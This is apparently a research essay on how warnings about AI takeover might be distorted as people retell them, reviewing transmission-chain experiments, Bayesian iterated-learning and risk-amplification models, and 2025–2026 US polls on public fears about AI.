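The best-known evidence for a pull toward the familiar is much older than these models. Frederic Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932 in a book later reissued as *Remembering* (1995), examined how changes made by many people build up. In the most famous one, English-speaking participants reproduced "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. According to Xu and Griffiths, many supernatural details dropped out or were replaced by things familiar from English culture. In another chain, an Egyptian hieroglyph that resembled an owl became a cat as one person after another drew it from memory.

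Both results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Bangerter and Lehmann (1997) note that Bartlett used only one chain and analysed the results informally. The owl might have become something else in a second chain. Nobody had measured participants' expectations in advance, either, and almost any change can look like a move toward the familiar in hindsight.

Bartlett also picked material he expected to change. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, quote his explanation that he wanted stories from a society very different from his participants' own. They argue that his results don't support the textbook lesson that memory is inherently unreliable. On their reading of his theory, people change material that doesn't fit their existing ideas but can be made to fit. Other material should stay much the same. Bartlett wrote in 1923 that stories often survive almost unchanged within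 a single group.

The takeover argument could therefore change more when retold in some groups than in others. Researchers who discuss it every week already expect each step, which would help them reconstruct one they had forgotten. Someone new to the argument who forgot the same step might fill the gap with a more familiar risk, such as job loss or misuse.

### Experiments that measured or created the prior

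To test the theorem, researchers need to know the prior before the chain begins. Otherwise they could call the chain's endpoint the prior, and no result could count against the theorem. Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky avoided this problem in 2007 by using a task for which earlier studies had established what people expect.

The 288 students learned how the length of one bar on a screen related to the height of another. Each student practised on 50 pairs with feedback, then predicted heights without feedback, and those predictions became the next student's practice pairs. The students formed 32 chains of nine. In eight chains, the first student learned that longer bars went with taller ones, the relationship people find easiest to learn. Another eight began with the reverse rule, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

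Twenty-eight of the 32 chains ended with the rule that longer bars go with taller ones. All eight that began with this rule kept it. The stronger evidence is that 20 of the other 24 also reached it, usually within a few generations. Three chains settled on the reverse rule and one didn't settle. The theorem allows for these exceptions, since a less likely rule should still appear sometimes, but nine generations in 32 chains are too few to check whether it appears as often as the prior implies.

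Xu and Griffiths gave two groups of students different expectations by training them to recognise fish from an imaginary fish farm. The fish had an average width of 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. The students then reproduced fish of various widths from memory, each working from the previous student's reproductions. Both sequences began with the same range of widths, but after 18 people the average was 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrow fish and 3.68 cm in the group trained on wide ones.

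The difference was in the predicted direction, but both averages were below the widths in the training, and the gap between the groups was less than half as large as it should have been. Xu and Griffiths suspected that students had brought their own ideas about fish to the experiment, so they ran another version without any training. It revealed a general bias that helps to explain the low averages. The training had only partly replaced the prior that students already had.

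The main comparison also has a statistical problem. It treated the 120 widths each student reproduced as 120 separate chains, but they all passed through the same 18 people, so one student with an unusual memory could have shifted every chain in a group. A second experiment is more convincing on this point, because each of 40 participants unknowingly reproduced their own earlier answers. The averages again differed by training group, at 3.32 cm and 4.01 cm (p = 0.021).

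The experiments with bar lengths and fish widths show that people's expectations can add up over a chain roughly as the theory describes, even when participants are trying to be accurate, though these tasks are very different from retelling arguments about AI. Experiments on stereotypes extend this to beliefs about people. In *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, participants learned personality traits for eight women and eight men, and the two sexes had identical traits at the start of each chain. Gender stereotypes emerged as people passed on what they remembered.

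However, unexpected details sometimes last through early retellings. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review of research on how culture spreads, describes an experiment with a story that both confirmed and contradicted gender stereotypes. People still reproduced the contradictory details in the first and second retellings. The takeover claim may persist in the same way, since a listener who forgets most of a conversation about AI could well remember that somebody mentioned machines seizing power. The simple model doesn't allow for a claim being easier to remember because it is surprising.

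### A scientific explanation with new main characters

In the study closest to retelling an unfamiliar technical argument, Bangerter and Lehmann wrote a 239-word account of human fertilisation in German, based on a textbook and checked by a professor of reproductive biology. Eleven chains of four psychology students then reproduced it. Each student studied the text for about 15 minutes, did something else for 10, and then wrote down as much as they could remember.

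The original mainly described processes. For example, muscle contractions and currents of liquid carry the egg and sperm to their meeting place, and hormones control the strength of the contractions. Bangerter and Lehmann predicted that students would turn this into a story about two characters, so they counted the kinds of verbs the students used and the subjects of those verbs.

| | Original | First retelling | Fourth retelling |
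|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that describe an action | 50% | 62% | 69% |
| Actions performed by a thing, such as a cell or hormone | 45% | 73% | 87% |
| Share of those things that are sperm or eggs | 40% | 63% | 68% |
| Descriptions of sperm movement in which the sperm travel by themselves | 20% | 39% | 55% |

One sentence from a pilot study shows how such a change can happen. In the original, semen "is deposited" in the vagina. Two retellings later, the sperm cells "arrive" there, and by the fourth retelling a couple of thousand of them "penetrate". No single step is a large error, but together they change the sperm from passive to aggressive.

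Bangerter and Lehmann expected students to project sex roles onto the cells, with active sperm and a passive egg, but found only weak support for this. Contrary to the prediction, the egg became less passive. The original always described it as transported, but only 73% of the relevant descriptions in the first retellings did. Descriptions of sperm travelling by themselves increased, but the increase was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.03), and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The evidence for a shift from processes to characters is stronger than the evidence for gender stereotypes, which Bangerter studied further in 2000.

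All the significant changes came in the first retelling, and the four generations after that did not differ significantly from one another. This is consistent with gradual drift, because the theory predicts that the first retelling will change a message most, as it does in the three-claim example. With only 11 chains, the experiment could easily have missed smaller changes later. Bangerter and Lehmann offer a different explanation. The first student cut the text by about half, which left later students with something short enough to remember. If so, people might keep a short message stable even if it hasn't reached their prior.

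The takeover argument is structured like the account of conception. In its central step, training rewards results and may produce goals that nobody chose. If people retold it the way the students retold the biology, they would shorten that step and make the AI system the main character, with its own wants and plans. "Training may produce goals nobody chose" might turn into "the AI wants power".

That would make the argument more familiar, but not by turning it into one about job loss. Many listeners know stories about machines that turn on their makers, and the retold argument could become one of them. It would still be about takeover and might sound more alarming than the original, but it would no longer include the reason for expecting a takeover. So retelling can make a warning more familiar without making it calmer, and a researcher who recorded only which of the three claims survived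 would miss the change.

Courvoisier, Clémence and Green (2013) studied a subject closer to AI takeover. Some of their 181 participants began with a text about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create black holes, and others began with a history of its construction. A second generation summarised the first generation's summaries. Two generations are too few to show where a message would settle, but comparing a controversial text with a descriptive one on the same subject would also be a good design for AI. More generally, *Transforming scientific information with everyday thinking*, a thesis on how science enters common sense, reports from correlational, experimental and field studies that people anchored new scientific information in their existing attitudes and beliefs.

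### Do conversations about AI fit the model?

The theorem's least realistic assumption is probably that everyone has the same prior. A software engineer and a call-centre worker may expect different things from a warning about AI, so a chain that passes through a mixed audience has no single prior to approach. Priors can also change over time, whereas the model keeps them fixed. Someone who hears several takeover warnings in a month will find the next one easier to recognise.

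Griffiths and Kalish also use "prior" to mean more than a person's existing beliefs. It covers everything that affects how easily a learner arrives at an idea, including the limits of working memory. A survey could find that many people consider AI takeover possible, but the argument for it might still be hard to retell because it has more steps than the argument about jobs. An experimenter would therefore need to measure more than beliefs.

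The model also gives each listener only one teller. In the three-claim example, a listener who hears about takeover once gives it a probability of 47%. Hearing about it from two people independently raises the probability to 88%, because both are unlikely to have made the same mistake. People who follow AI news hear from many sources, which should protect unfamiliar claims. The protection is weaker when those sources all repeat one misleading headline, because together they are then little better than a single teller.

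Another advantage of conversation over written chains is that listeners can ask questions. Someone who hears that AI will take over can reply, "You mean our jobs?", and the teller can correct them. Bartlett studied written retelling, though Ost and Costall point out that he recognised it differs greatly from telling a story to an audience. But he also thought people were more careful in experiments than in everyday life, where changes would come more easily.

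Listeners in the model also know exactly how often tellers garble their messages. In practice, people may be overconfident that they have understood. If listeners in the three-claim example think that messages go wrong 5% of the time, when the true figure is still 20%, they trust what they hear too much, and takeover settles at about 20% instead of 10%. Overconfident listeners would therefore repeat an unfamiliar claim more often than listeners who know the true error rate, although some would be talking about takeover only because they had misheard a remark about jobs.

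The model also leaves out the fact that people can stay silent. If 10% of listeners believe in takeover but are three times as likely to speak as everyone else, 25% of the next tellers will talk about takeover. If they are instead less likely than others to speak because the subject seems strange, the share will be below 10%.

Finally, the theorem concerns what people think a message means, and the model does not cover claims that people understand but reject. A listener can say, "My brother thinks AI is going to seize power, which is ridiculous," and pass on the takeover claim intact while rejecting it.

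## The case that the audience's starting view decides the direction

Someone who calls his brother's fear of AI ridiculous makes the warning less alarming when he repeats it, while a worried listener might make it more alarming. Moussaïd and colleagues concluded from their experiment on triclosan that people change messages in this way to fit their own views. Their paper's title mentions only amplification, however, and the average result looks like a simple preference for bad news.

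### Fifteen chains of conversations

In April 2013 the researchers invited 12 people to each of 15 sessions. Some didn't turn up, so the chains had between 7 and 12 members, and the analysis covered at most the first ten. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google's results for "Triclosan". A second person joined the first, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. Then the first person left, a third came in to talk to the second, and so on. Everyone rated the danger before and after the conversations by marking a line from "Not dangerous at all" to "Extremely dangerous".

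Listeners could ask questions, but most of the information disappeared. The researchers identified 61 units of information in the transcripts, such as a particular side effect in mice. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. People in that chain also introduced seven new units, two of which survived.

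The chains also diverged in content. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's first message were missing from another chain's first message, and by the tenth position, the figure was 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding, and a third on environmental damage.

Much of this divergence probably came from the messages getting shorter. If two people each pick 30 of the 61 units at random, about 51% of one person's units will be missing from the other's, and if they pick only five each, about 92% will be. The observed figures are close to these, as if each chain had kept a roughly random handful of facts. Under attenuation toward priors, we would expect the chains to settle on a few familiar stories instead, but almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan, so they may not have had a familiar story to settle on.

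The tone of the messages changed more regularly than their content. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth message had about 24% as many negative statements as the first and 11% as many positive ones, so the ratio of negative to positive roughly doubled. Yet facts about side effects were not significantly more likely to survive than other facts, such as where triclosan is found. The change in tone may therefore have come more from the judgements people expressed than from the facts they remembered.

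### How much tellers bend a message

Moussaïd and colleagues divided the number of negative statements each participant made by the number that participant had heard, and did the same for positive statements. Most participants favoured negative statements, but some favoured positive statements and others treated both alike. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to favour negative statements more (correlation 0.25, p = 0.019).

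This correlation is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the differences between people. Participants also gave their ratings after their conversations, so the cause might run the other way. Spending several minutes warning a stranger about triclosan may have made some of them worry about it.

A follow-up, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, avoided this problem by asking people about triclosan before they read anything. The 141 participants in the analysis read the same six articles, and each wrote one message to inform another person. Those who were more concerned at the start wrote more negative messages (correlation 0.287, p < 0.001). Half of the participants had just done a stressful task, but this did not detectably change the link between their initial concern and how negative their messages were.

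The articles people read affected how negative their messages were far more than their initial views did. In the articles, 81% of statements were negative. The study's regression implies that even an unstressed writer with no initial concern would write a roughly 70% negative message. Unconcerned people toned the articles down a little but didn't make them reassuring.

The follow-up also allows a rough comparison between a worried audience and a calmer one. Participants in the original chains had an average initial concern of 65 out of 100, and their messages became more negative along the chain. In the follow-up, average initial concern was 30, and the share of negative statements fell from 81% in the articles to about 77% in the messages of unstressed writers and 73% in those of stressed writers.

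This fits the idea that the audience's starting view decides the direction, but the comparison is loose. The original experiment used speech and up to ten retellings, while the follow-up used writing and only one. The original experiment also measured initial concern with a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics, not about triclosan. The fall from 81% to 77% is also small enough to be due to chance.

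The result also depends on the measure. Negative statements rose from 36% of all statements, including neutral ones, in the articles to 43% in the unstressed writers' messages, which suggests amplification. But positive statements rose proportionally more, from 9% to 13%, so the negative share of non-neutral statements fell slightly, which suggests a slight calming.

### A model with feedback

Moussaïd and colleagues turned their findings into a model with two steps. In the first, a message changes the listener's mind. If a is the listener's initial concern and m is the message's share of negative statements, both between 0 and 1, the listener's new concern c is

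c = a + s(m − a).

The number s measures how much a message influences the listener, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt its tone completely. The researchers estimated s at 0.45, so a listener with a concern of 0.30 who hears a message that is 90% negative moves to 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.57.

In the second step, the listener retells the message and changes it. The number of negative statements goes up by one with probability c and down by one with probability 1 − c. The number of positive statements goes up by one with probability 1 − c and down by one with probability c. In the example, c is 0.57, so the listener is slightly more likely to add a negative statement than to remove one.

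The preprint of the experiment reverses this second rule, so that worried tellers would add reassurances. This is almost certainly an error, because worried tellers made messages more alarming in both the experiment and the published simulations. The calculations below use the corrected rule.

The researchers simulated chains in which people's initial concern varied as much as in the experiment. At the tenth position, neither the simulated messages nor opinions differed significantly from the real ones (p = 0.57 and p = 0.08). This is weak support for the model, because only ten of the 15 chains had ten or more members, and a test with so few chains would detect only large differences. The model also leaves out one of the experiment's main findings, that messages shrank to about a quarter of their original length. It adds statements as often as it removes them.

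The estimate of s has a problem too. It comes from a graph that plots the change in each person's rating against the distance between the message and their initial rating. Both quantities subtract the same initial rating. If someone marked the line too low at the start, their rating would later seem to have risen, and the message would seem more alarming relative to their view. Even if initial ratings, messages and final ratings were completely unrelated but equally variable, the graph would have a slope of 0.5, close to the 0.45 the researchers found.

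People's initial and final ratings are probably related, which would make this artefact smaller. The stress experiment also gave a similar value, 0.43, for its unstressed group, based on average ratings, in which such errors mostly cancel out. The value for the stressed group was only 0.23.

### Where the tipping point lies

Moussaïd and colleagues explored the model by simulation and gave no formula for when a message grows more alarming, but one follows from the model's expected values. A teller with concern c changes the number of negative statements by c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 on average, and the number of positive statements by the same amount in the other direction. The negative share therefore tends to rise if c is above 0.5 and fall if it is below. With s = 0.45, c is 0.55a + 0.45m, so a message tends to grow more alarming if

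m > (0.5 − 0.55a) / 0.45.

For an audience with an initial concern of 0.65, as in the experiment, the tipping point is 32% negative statements. Even a mostly reassuring message, with 40% negative statements, would tend to become more alarming. At a concern of 0.3 the tipping point is 74%, and at 0.1 it is 99%, so an audience that sees almost no danger would make nearly any warning less alarming.

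The less people are influenced by what they hear, the more the outcome depends on their starting view. With the stressed group's value (s = 0.23), an audience at 0.65 would make practically every message more alarming, and an audience at 0.3 would make every message calmer. If people adopted each message's tone completely (s = 1), their starting view would make no difference, and any message more than half negative would grow more alarming.

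These tipping points are much less certain than the formula makes them look. The researchers fitted the line 0.45 × (m − a) − 0.14 to their data, but the model omits the −0.14. Taken literally, the full line means that a message had to be 31 points more negative than the listener's initial concern before it raised that concern. This might reflect a mismatch of scales, since a message with 65% negative statements doesn't necessarily express the same worry as a mark 65% of the way along a line.

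The model also assumes that someone at the exact middle of the scale treats good and bad news equally. With a negativity bias, that balance point would be lower. The last column of this table sets it at a concern of 0.4, purely for illustration.

| Audience's initial concern | Tipping point in the model | With the dropped −0.14 restored | With a negativity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 32% | 63% | 9% |
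| 0.3 | 74% | Above 100%, so every message calms | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99% | Above 100%, so every message calms | 77% |

The illustrative AI takeover argument has a negative share of 75%. An audience with a concern of 0.65 would make it more alarming in all three versions of the model. For an audience with a concern of 0.3, whether it becomes more alarming depends on details that the triclosan experiment can't settle.

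The last column also shows that a negativity bias and an effect of the audience's view are compatible. Participants in the triclosan chains were already worried on average, so either could explain why their messages became more negative. To separate the two, researchers would need to run full chains of people who start out unconcerned.

### Overshooting the audience's own view

The feedback model differs from convergence on the prior in where messages end up. In the convergence model, retelling changes a message less as it approaches the level of alarm that listeners expect. In the feedback model, a worried audience keeps adding warnings even after the message has become more alarming than the audience's own view. These warnings make the next listener more worried, and that listener adds more.

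If a message has N positive and negative statements in total, its expected negative share after one retelling is roughly m + (2c − 1)/N. For a message with 15 negative and 5 positive statements, this gives:

| Audience's initial concern | Start | After 10 retellings | After 30 retellings | Convergence model, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 75% | 99% | 100% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 75% | 77% | 30% |
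| 0.1 | 75% | 62% | 9% | 10% |

The last column assumes that people expect a message to be as negative as their own view of the danger. The two models then predict different directions for the worried audience, because convergence would make the message slightly calmer.

The middle row is an average, so it doesn't show what single chains would do. The message starts almost exactly at the tipping point, so chance determines whether it becomes very alarming or very reassuring. In their simulations, Moussaïd and colleagues also found that chains near the tipping point ended at one extreme or the other, and that even a balanced message in a neutral audience could become extreme.

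Chance also matters away from the tipping point. When a balanced message of 20 statements passes through an audience at 0.65, the first retelling raises the negative share by less than one percentage point on average, while random changes typically move it by several points in either direction. A handful of chains could easily become less negative over the first few retellings, despite the average rise. Shorter messages reach the extremes faster.

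Opinions overshoot less than messages do. A listener with a concern of 0.65 who hears an entirely negative message moves to 0.81, because their starting view still makes up 55% of their new one.

The best evidence against overshooting comes from Jagiello and Hills' retelling chains about nuclear power and food additives. In their equation, the gap between more and less negative messages shrinks by more than 40% with each retelling, whereas overshooting requires the gap to grow. The equation also implies that less-informed readers who rate a danger at only 10 out of 100 would still settle on messages about 67% negative. In those data, the audience's starting view affected how alarming messages became, but a balanced message would become more alarming even among people who saw little danger.

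Errors in counting statements make such gaps appear to shrink faster than they do, so the equation doesn't rule out overshooting. A direct test would give similar audiences two messages about the same hazard, one well above the tipping point and one well below. The two sets of retelling chains should grow more alike if people pull messages toward what they expect, but move further apart if tellers' views and messages feed back on each other as in the triclosan model.

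### Like-minded and mixed audiences

Feedback makes a like-minded group more extreme. Suppose two groups hear the same balanced message of 20 statements, one with an initial concern of 0.65 and the other with 0.35. After about 30 retellings, the message is entirely negative in the first group and entirely positive in the second. The last listeners have a concern of 0.81 in the first group and 0.19 in the second. The gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 62, although both started with the same message.

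Moussaïd and colleagues cite research showing that people often talk within clusters of like-minded people, which would favour such an outcome. Their own chains were more mixed, with initial views averaging 65 and a standard deviation of 22 points.

In the model, a mixed audience changes a message, on average, as a uniform audience with the same mean concern would, provided that worried and unworried people retell it in random order. The result can differ if the worried people go first. For example, a message with three warnings and two reassurances is 60% negative. An audience with a concern of 0.3 would tend to make it less alarming, because 60% is below their tipping point of 74%. But if three people with a concern of 0.65 retell it first, its expected negative share rises to 78%, and the same unworried audience would then tend to make it more alarming. This could happen to a warning about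 AI that circulates among worried researchers before it reaches the public.

Convergence on the prior is also more complicated when listeners have different priors. *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule* (Ferdinand and Zuidema, 2009) simulated groups of such listeners, with each generation learning from the pooled statements of the one before. With sampling listeners, the long-run result was the average of what each kind of listener would have produced in a group of their own. If one kind would settle at 10% takeover claims and the other at 50%, a group with equal numbers of both would settle at 30%. The results for maximising listeners followed no such simple rule.

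In a chain where each person hears only the previous one, people who rewrite heavily can count for more than people who repeat faithfully. Suppose half of the retellers expect AI warnings to score 40 out of 100 for alarm but mostly repeat what they hear, so that 90% of their version comes from the message and 10% from their expectation. The other half expect a score of 90 and rewrite freely, with 30% from the message and 70% from their expectation. If they come in random order, the average score settles at

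(0.1 × 40 + 0.7 × 90) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 84,

well above 65, the midpoint between the two expectations. The faithful half simply pass on what the others wrote.

*When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) examined chains of people with different priors, in which those with extreme priors can have an outsized influence on the result. A survey of average concern about AI could therefore mislead anyone trying to predict how a warning will change, because they would also need to know whose retellings change it most.

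### Hearing from several people

Most people hear about AI from more than one person, and this can create a tipping point that determines which danger a message describes. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) models a large population in which each learner hears remarks from several members of the previous generation. The paper is about two competing grammars, but the same mathematics applies to two claims about AI.

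Suppose listeners expect a remark about AI to concern job loss with 60% probability and takeover with 40%. Each listener hears three remarks from people chosen at random, and 5% of remarks are garbled. With a single teller, 60% of sampling listeners would end up holding the job-loss claim whatever the starting point. With three, the outcome depends on how many people hold each claim at the start. If more than about 45% of the population starts with the job-loss claim, roughly 98% end up holding it. If fewer do, takeover dominates, even though listeners considered it less likely from the outset.

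This happens because listeners give the majority more weight than its share of the remarks warrants. Someone who hears two remarks about takeover and one about job loss assumes that all three mean the same thing and that one is garbled. Each correct remark is 19 times as likely as a garbled one (0.95 / 0.05), so the evidence favours takeover by 19 to 1. After allowing for the prior, the listener gives takeover a probability of 93%, although only two of the three remarks were about it. As a result, the more common claim's share grows in every generation.

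Hearing a claim from two people makes a listener more likely to understand it correctly, but in this model a claim that few people repeat disappears faster than if each listener had only one source. Ferdinand and Zuidema also found that groups of sampling listeners stopped matching their prior once each listener had several tellers. Maximising listeners behaved almost as if one teller had given them more information.

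To get this result, Smith assumes that listeners look for a single meaning behind everything they hear. Smith concedes that convergence on the prior might return if listeners allowed for tellers who mean different things. In practice, someone who hears one friend worry about jobs and another about machines seizing power can conclude that the friends have different worries.

*Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2019) analyses long chains in which messages randomly change or get lost. In the model, people who hear from more than a certain number of independent chains learn the truth fully, and people who hear from fewer learn nothing.

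### Worried about what?

The main weakness of the triclosan model for AI is that it represents a listener's view as a single number. That makes sense for a single product, but someone might put their concern about AI and jobs at 0.7 and their concern about AI takeover at 0.2, which give tipping points of 26% and 87%. The illustrative argument is 75% negative, so whether that person makes it more or less alarming depends on which danger they think it describes, and the model doesn't include that judgment.

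It may not matter much whether a triclosan warning is about breast-feeding or environmental damage, because both are reasons to avoid the product. But someone who wants to prevent AI takeover may support quite different policies from someone who wants to protect jobs.

One way to repair the model is to have listeners interpret the message before they tilt it. In the earlier example with three claims, only 38% of first listeners took a takeover warning to be about takeover. Suppose these listeners have the concerns just described, plus a concern of 0.6 about misuse, which has a tipping point of 38%. Those who took the warning to be about takeover would then tend to make it calmer, while those who took it to be about jobs or misuse would make it more alarming.

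The average message could become more alarming even though the takeover argument had become rarer and less alarming. The numbers are invented and the combined model is untested, but it shows that a single measure of how worried people are about AI isn't enough to predict how they will change a warning when they retell it.

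## What listeners already believe about the dangers of AI

In the three-claim example, a listener who expects 10% of AI warnings to be about takeover, and then hears the takeover claim, gives a 47% probability to having heard it correctly. With a 30% prior and the same error rate, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. It reaches 50% at a prior of one in nine, or about 11%. Takeover warnings therefore turn quickly into other claims only if listeners rarely expect them.

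### Job loss comes first

Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. When Gallup (2026) asked about the next 10 years, 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025.

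Pew also found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The size of that middle group depends partly on the answers a survey offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different wordings. Many people chose a middle answer when one was offered, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

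Fewer people worry about their own work. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 28% of adults were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. The figure is still only about 40% when the 30% who weren't working are excluded. But someone who feels safe at work can easily assume that a warning about AI is about other people's jobs, and the prediction that takeover claims turn into job-loss claims requires only that assumption.

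The largest survey on specific dangers was conducted for the AI company Anthropic (2026) by the pollster YouGov, which questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, at 64%, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Only those three harms worried a majority, but every harm on the list worried at least a quarter, so the share worried about AI "going rogue" was between 25% and 50%. Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than rogue AI.

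Anthropic also points out that each of the most common fears is older than AI. People already knew about automation causing unemployment and social media spreading falsehoods. Attenuation toward priors would produce roughly this pattern if Americans had been hearing about AI for several years and fitting it to dangers they knew. The same pattern would appear if those dangers were the most likely ones.

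### Polls on loss of control since July 2026

Takeover looks much less obscure in more recent polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, more people were still concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Among those who picked one of the two, 39% picked autonomous agents, the danger closer to takeover.

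CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In an AP-NORC poll that month, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

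Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes another September poll, for Politico, in which about two thirds of the public saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were almost certain that it could, and 22% put the risk at very small or zero.

None of these questions appeared in Anthropic's 2025 survey, so we can't tell how much fear of takeover has grown. Worry may also have been at a temporary peak during the polling. Quinnipiac's announcement mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and Landymore notes that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning and that the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. But this news should have made a takeover warning easier to recognise in September 2026 than a year earlier, even if worry later subsided.

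### Differences by age, education, party and use of AI

| | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Will AI lead to fewer jobs? (Pew Research Center) | 18–29: 73%; 30–49: 74%; 50–64: 72%; 65 and over: 63% |
| Education | Worried about AI causing job loss? (Anthropic) | Nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less |
| Party | Worried about AI causing job loss? (Anthropic) | Democrats 67%, Republicans 62% |
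| Party | Worried about losing your own job or hours? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Democrats 37%, Republicans 21% |
| 2024 vote | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity? (Landymore) | Harris voters 70%, Trump voters 60% |
| Use of AI at work | Worried about AI causing job loss? (Anthropic) | Every day 54%, never 70% |

How listeners interpret a warning about AI depends more on which danger worries them most than on how worried they are overall. Democrats are somewhat more worried than Republicans about job loss, and Harris voters are somewhat more likely than Trump voters to think AI could destroy humanity. Because both differences run in the same direction, someone's party is little help in predicting which danger they will think of first.

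In Pew's survey, people aged 65 and over were the age group most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (59%), but the least likely to expect fewer jobs. They may be more worried about dangers other than job loss, and if so, they would be less likely to turn a takeover warning into one about jobs when they retell it. Among adults under 30, the share expecting job losses rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

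In Anthropic's data, people who used AI daily for both work and personal life were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the outlook of early adopters. But in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. People who use a chatbot every day also haven't necessarily heard the argument about takeover.

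People who build AI differ more sharply from the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The takeover argument starts from the premise that a system is more capable than its overseers, and someone in the AI industry could easily forget that many listeners find this premise strange.

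### Why a ranking of worries isn't a prior

These surveys measure concern, or sometimes how likely people think a disaster is. The model of interpretation instead requires the probability that a listener assigns, before hearing a warning about AI, to the warning being about takeover.

Someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible may still know exactly what an anxious AI researcher is talking about. But someone terrified of takeover may assume that a colleague complaining about AI is worried about jobs, because that is the usual complaint among colleagues.

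People can think an AI catastrophe is likely without worrying much about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A poll that asked only about priorities would have made the belief that extinction is likely seem rare.

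The percentages in Anthropic's survey also can't serve directly as a listener's priors over what a message means. Those priors must add up to 100%, while the survey's top three worries add up to 172% because people can have several worries at once. Dividing each figure by the total would fix the sum, but the figures still wouldn't measure how often each worry comes up in conversation. A harm that mildly worries most people might come up less often than one that a few people talk about constantly.

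The triclosan model of how tellers shift a message toward their own view requires each person's level of concern, but polls usually report the share of people above some threshold. Anthropic's survey counted anyone who chose at least 2 on a five-point scale as worried. An answer of 2 is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts the model's tipping point at 81% negative statements. The illustrative takeover argument is 75% negative, so some of the people counted as worried would tend to make it less alarming.

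Open questions provide evidence better suited to the interpretation model, because the pollster doesn't supply the dangers. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons Americans gave in their own words for calling AI unsafe were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it and that it lacks sufficient control and regulation. Misuse is on that list, but job loss isn't, perhaps because people don't think of unemployment when they hear the word "unsafe". The first reason, inaccurate information, isn't among the three claims. Listeners who have that concern in mind could easily turn a warning about AI systems that do things nobody intended into a complaint that chatbots make mistakes.

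People's own reasons for worrying about AI are different from their guesses about what someone else means, and those guesses depend on who is speaking. Most listeners would probably expect a union leader to talk about jobs and a police officer to talk about fraud. To measure these expectations, a researcher could give people an incomplete remark, such as "she said AI could take over", vary who "she" is, and ask what she meant. There is little research to build on. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, was almost absent from the empirical ones.

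### What people take from their first warning

Experiments that test responses to a single warning can at least show whether people notice which danger it describes. The largest such study, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, used headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. It consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

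The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe. If readers had taken them as warnings about a more familiar danger, they should have become more worried about that danger instead. So a clear headline can convey its subject even to readers who worry more about other dangers.

This is weaker evidence against attenuation than it may seem. The headlines and the questions that followed both named the danger, so readers had few gaps to fill. In the three-claim example, this would correspond to a very low error rate, at which takeover survives many retellings. Readers also didn't have to reproduce the headline from memory. They remained much more concerned about present problems, including job losses, than about future catastrophes. Someone who half-remembers the headline a week later might fall back on their concerns about present problems.

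Menon and Zhang tested how people respond to warnings about a danger they already expected. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) explains that they surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (by 2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group saw no date. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

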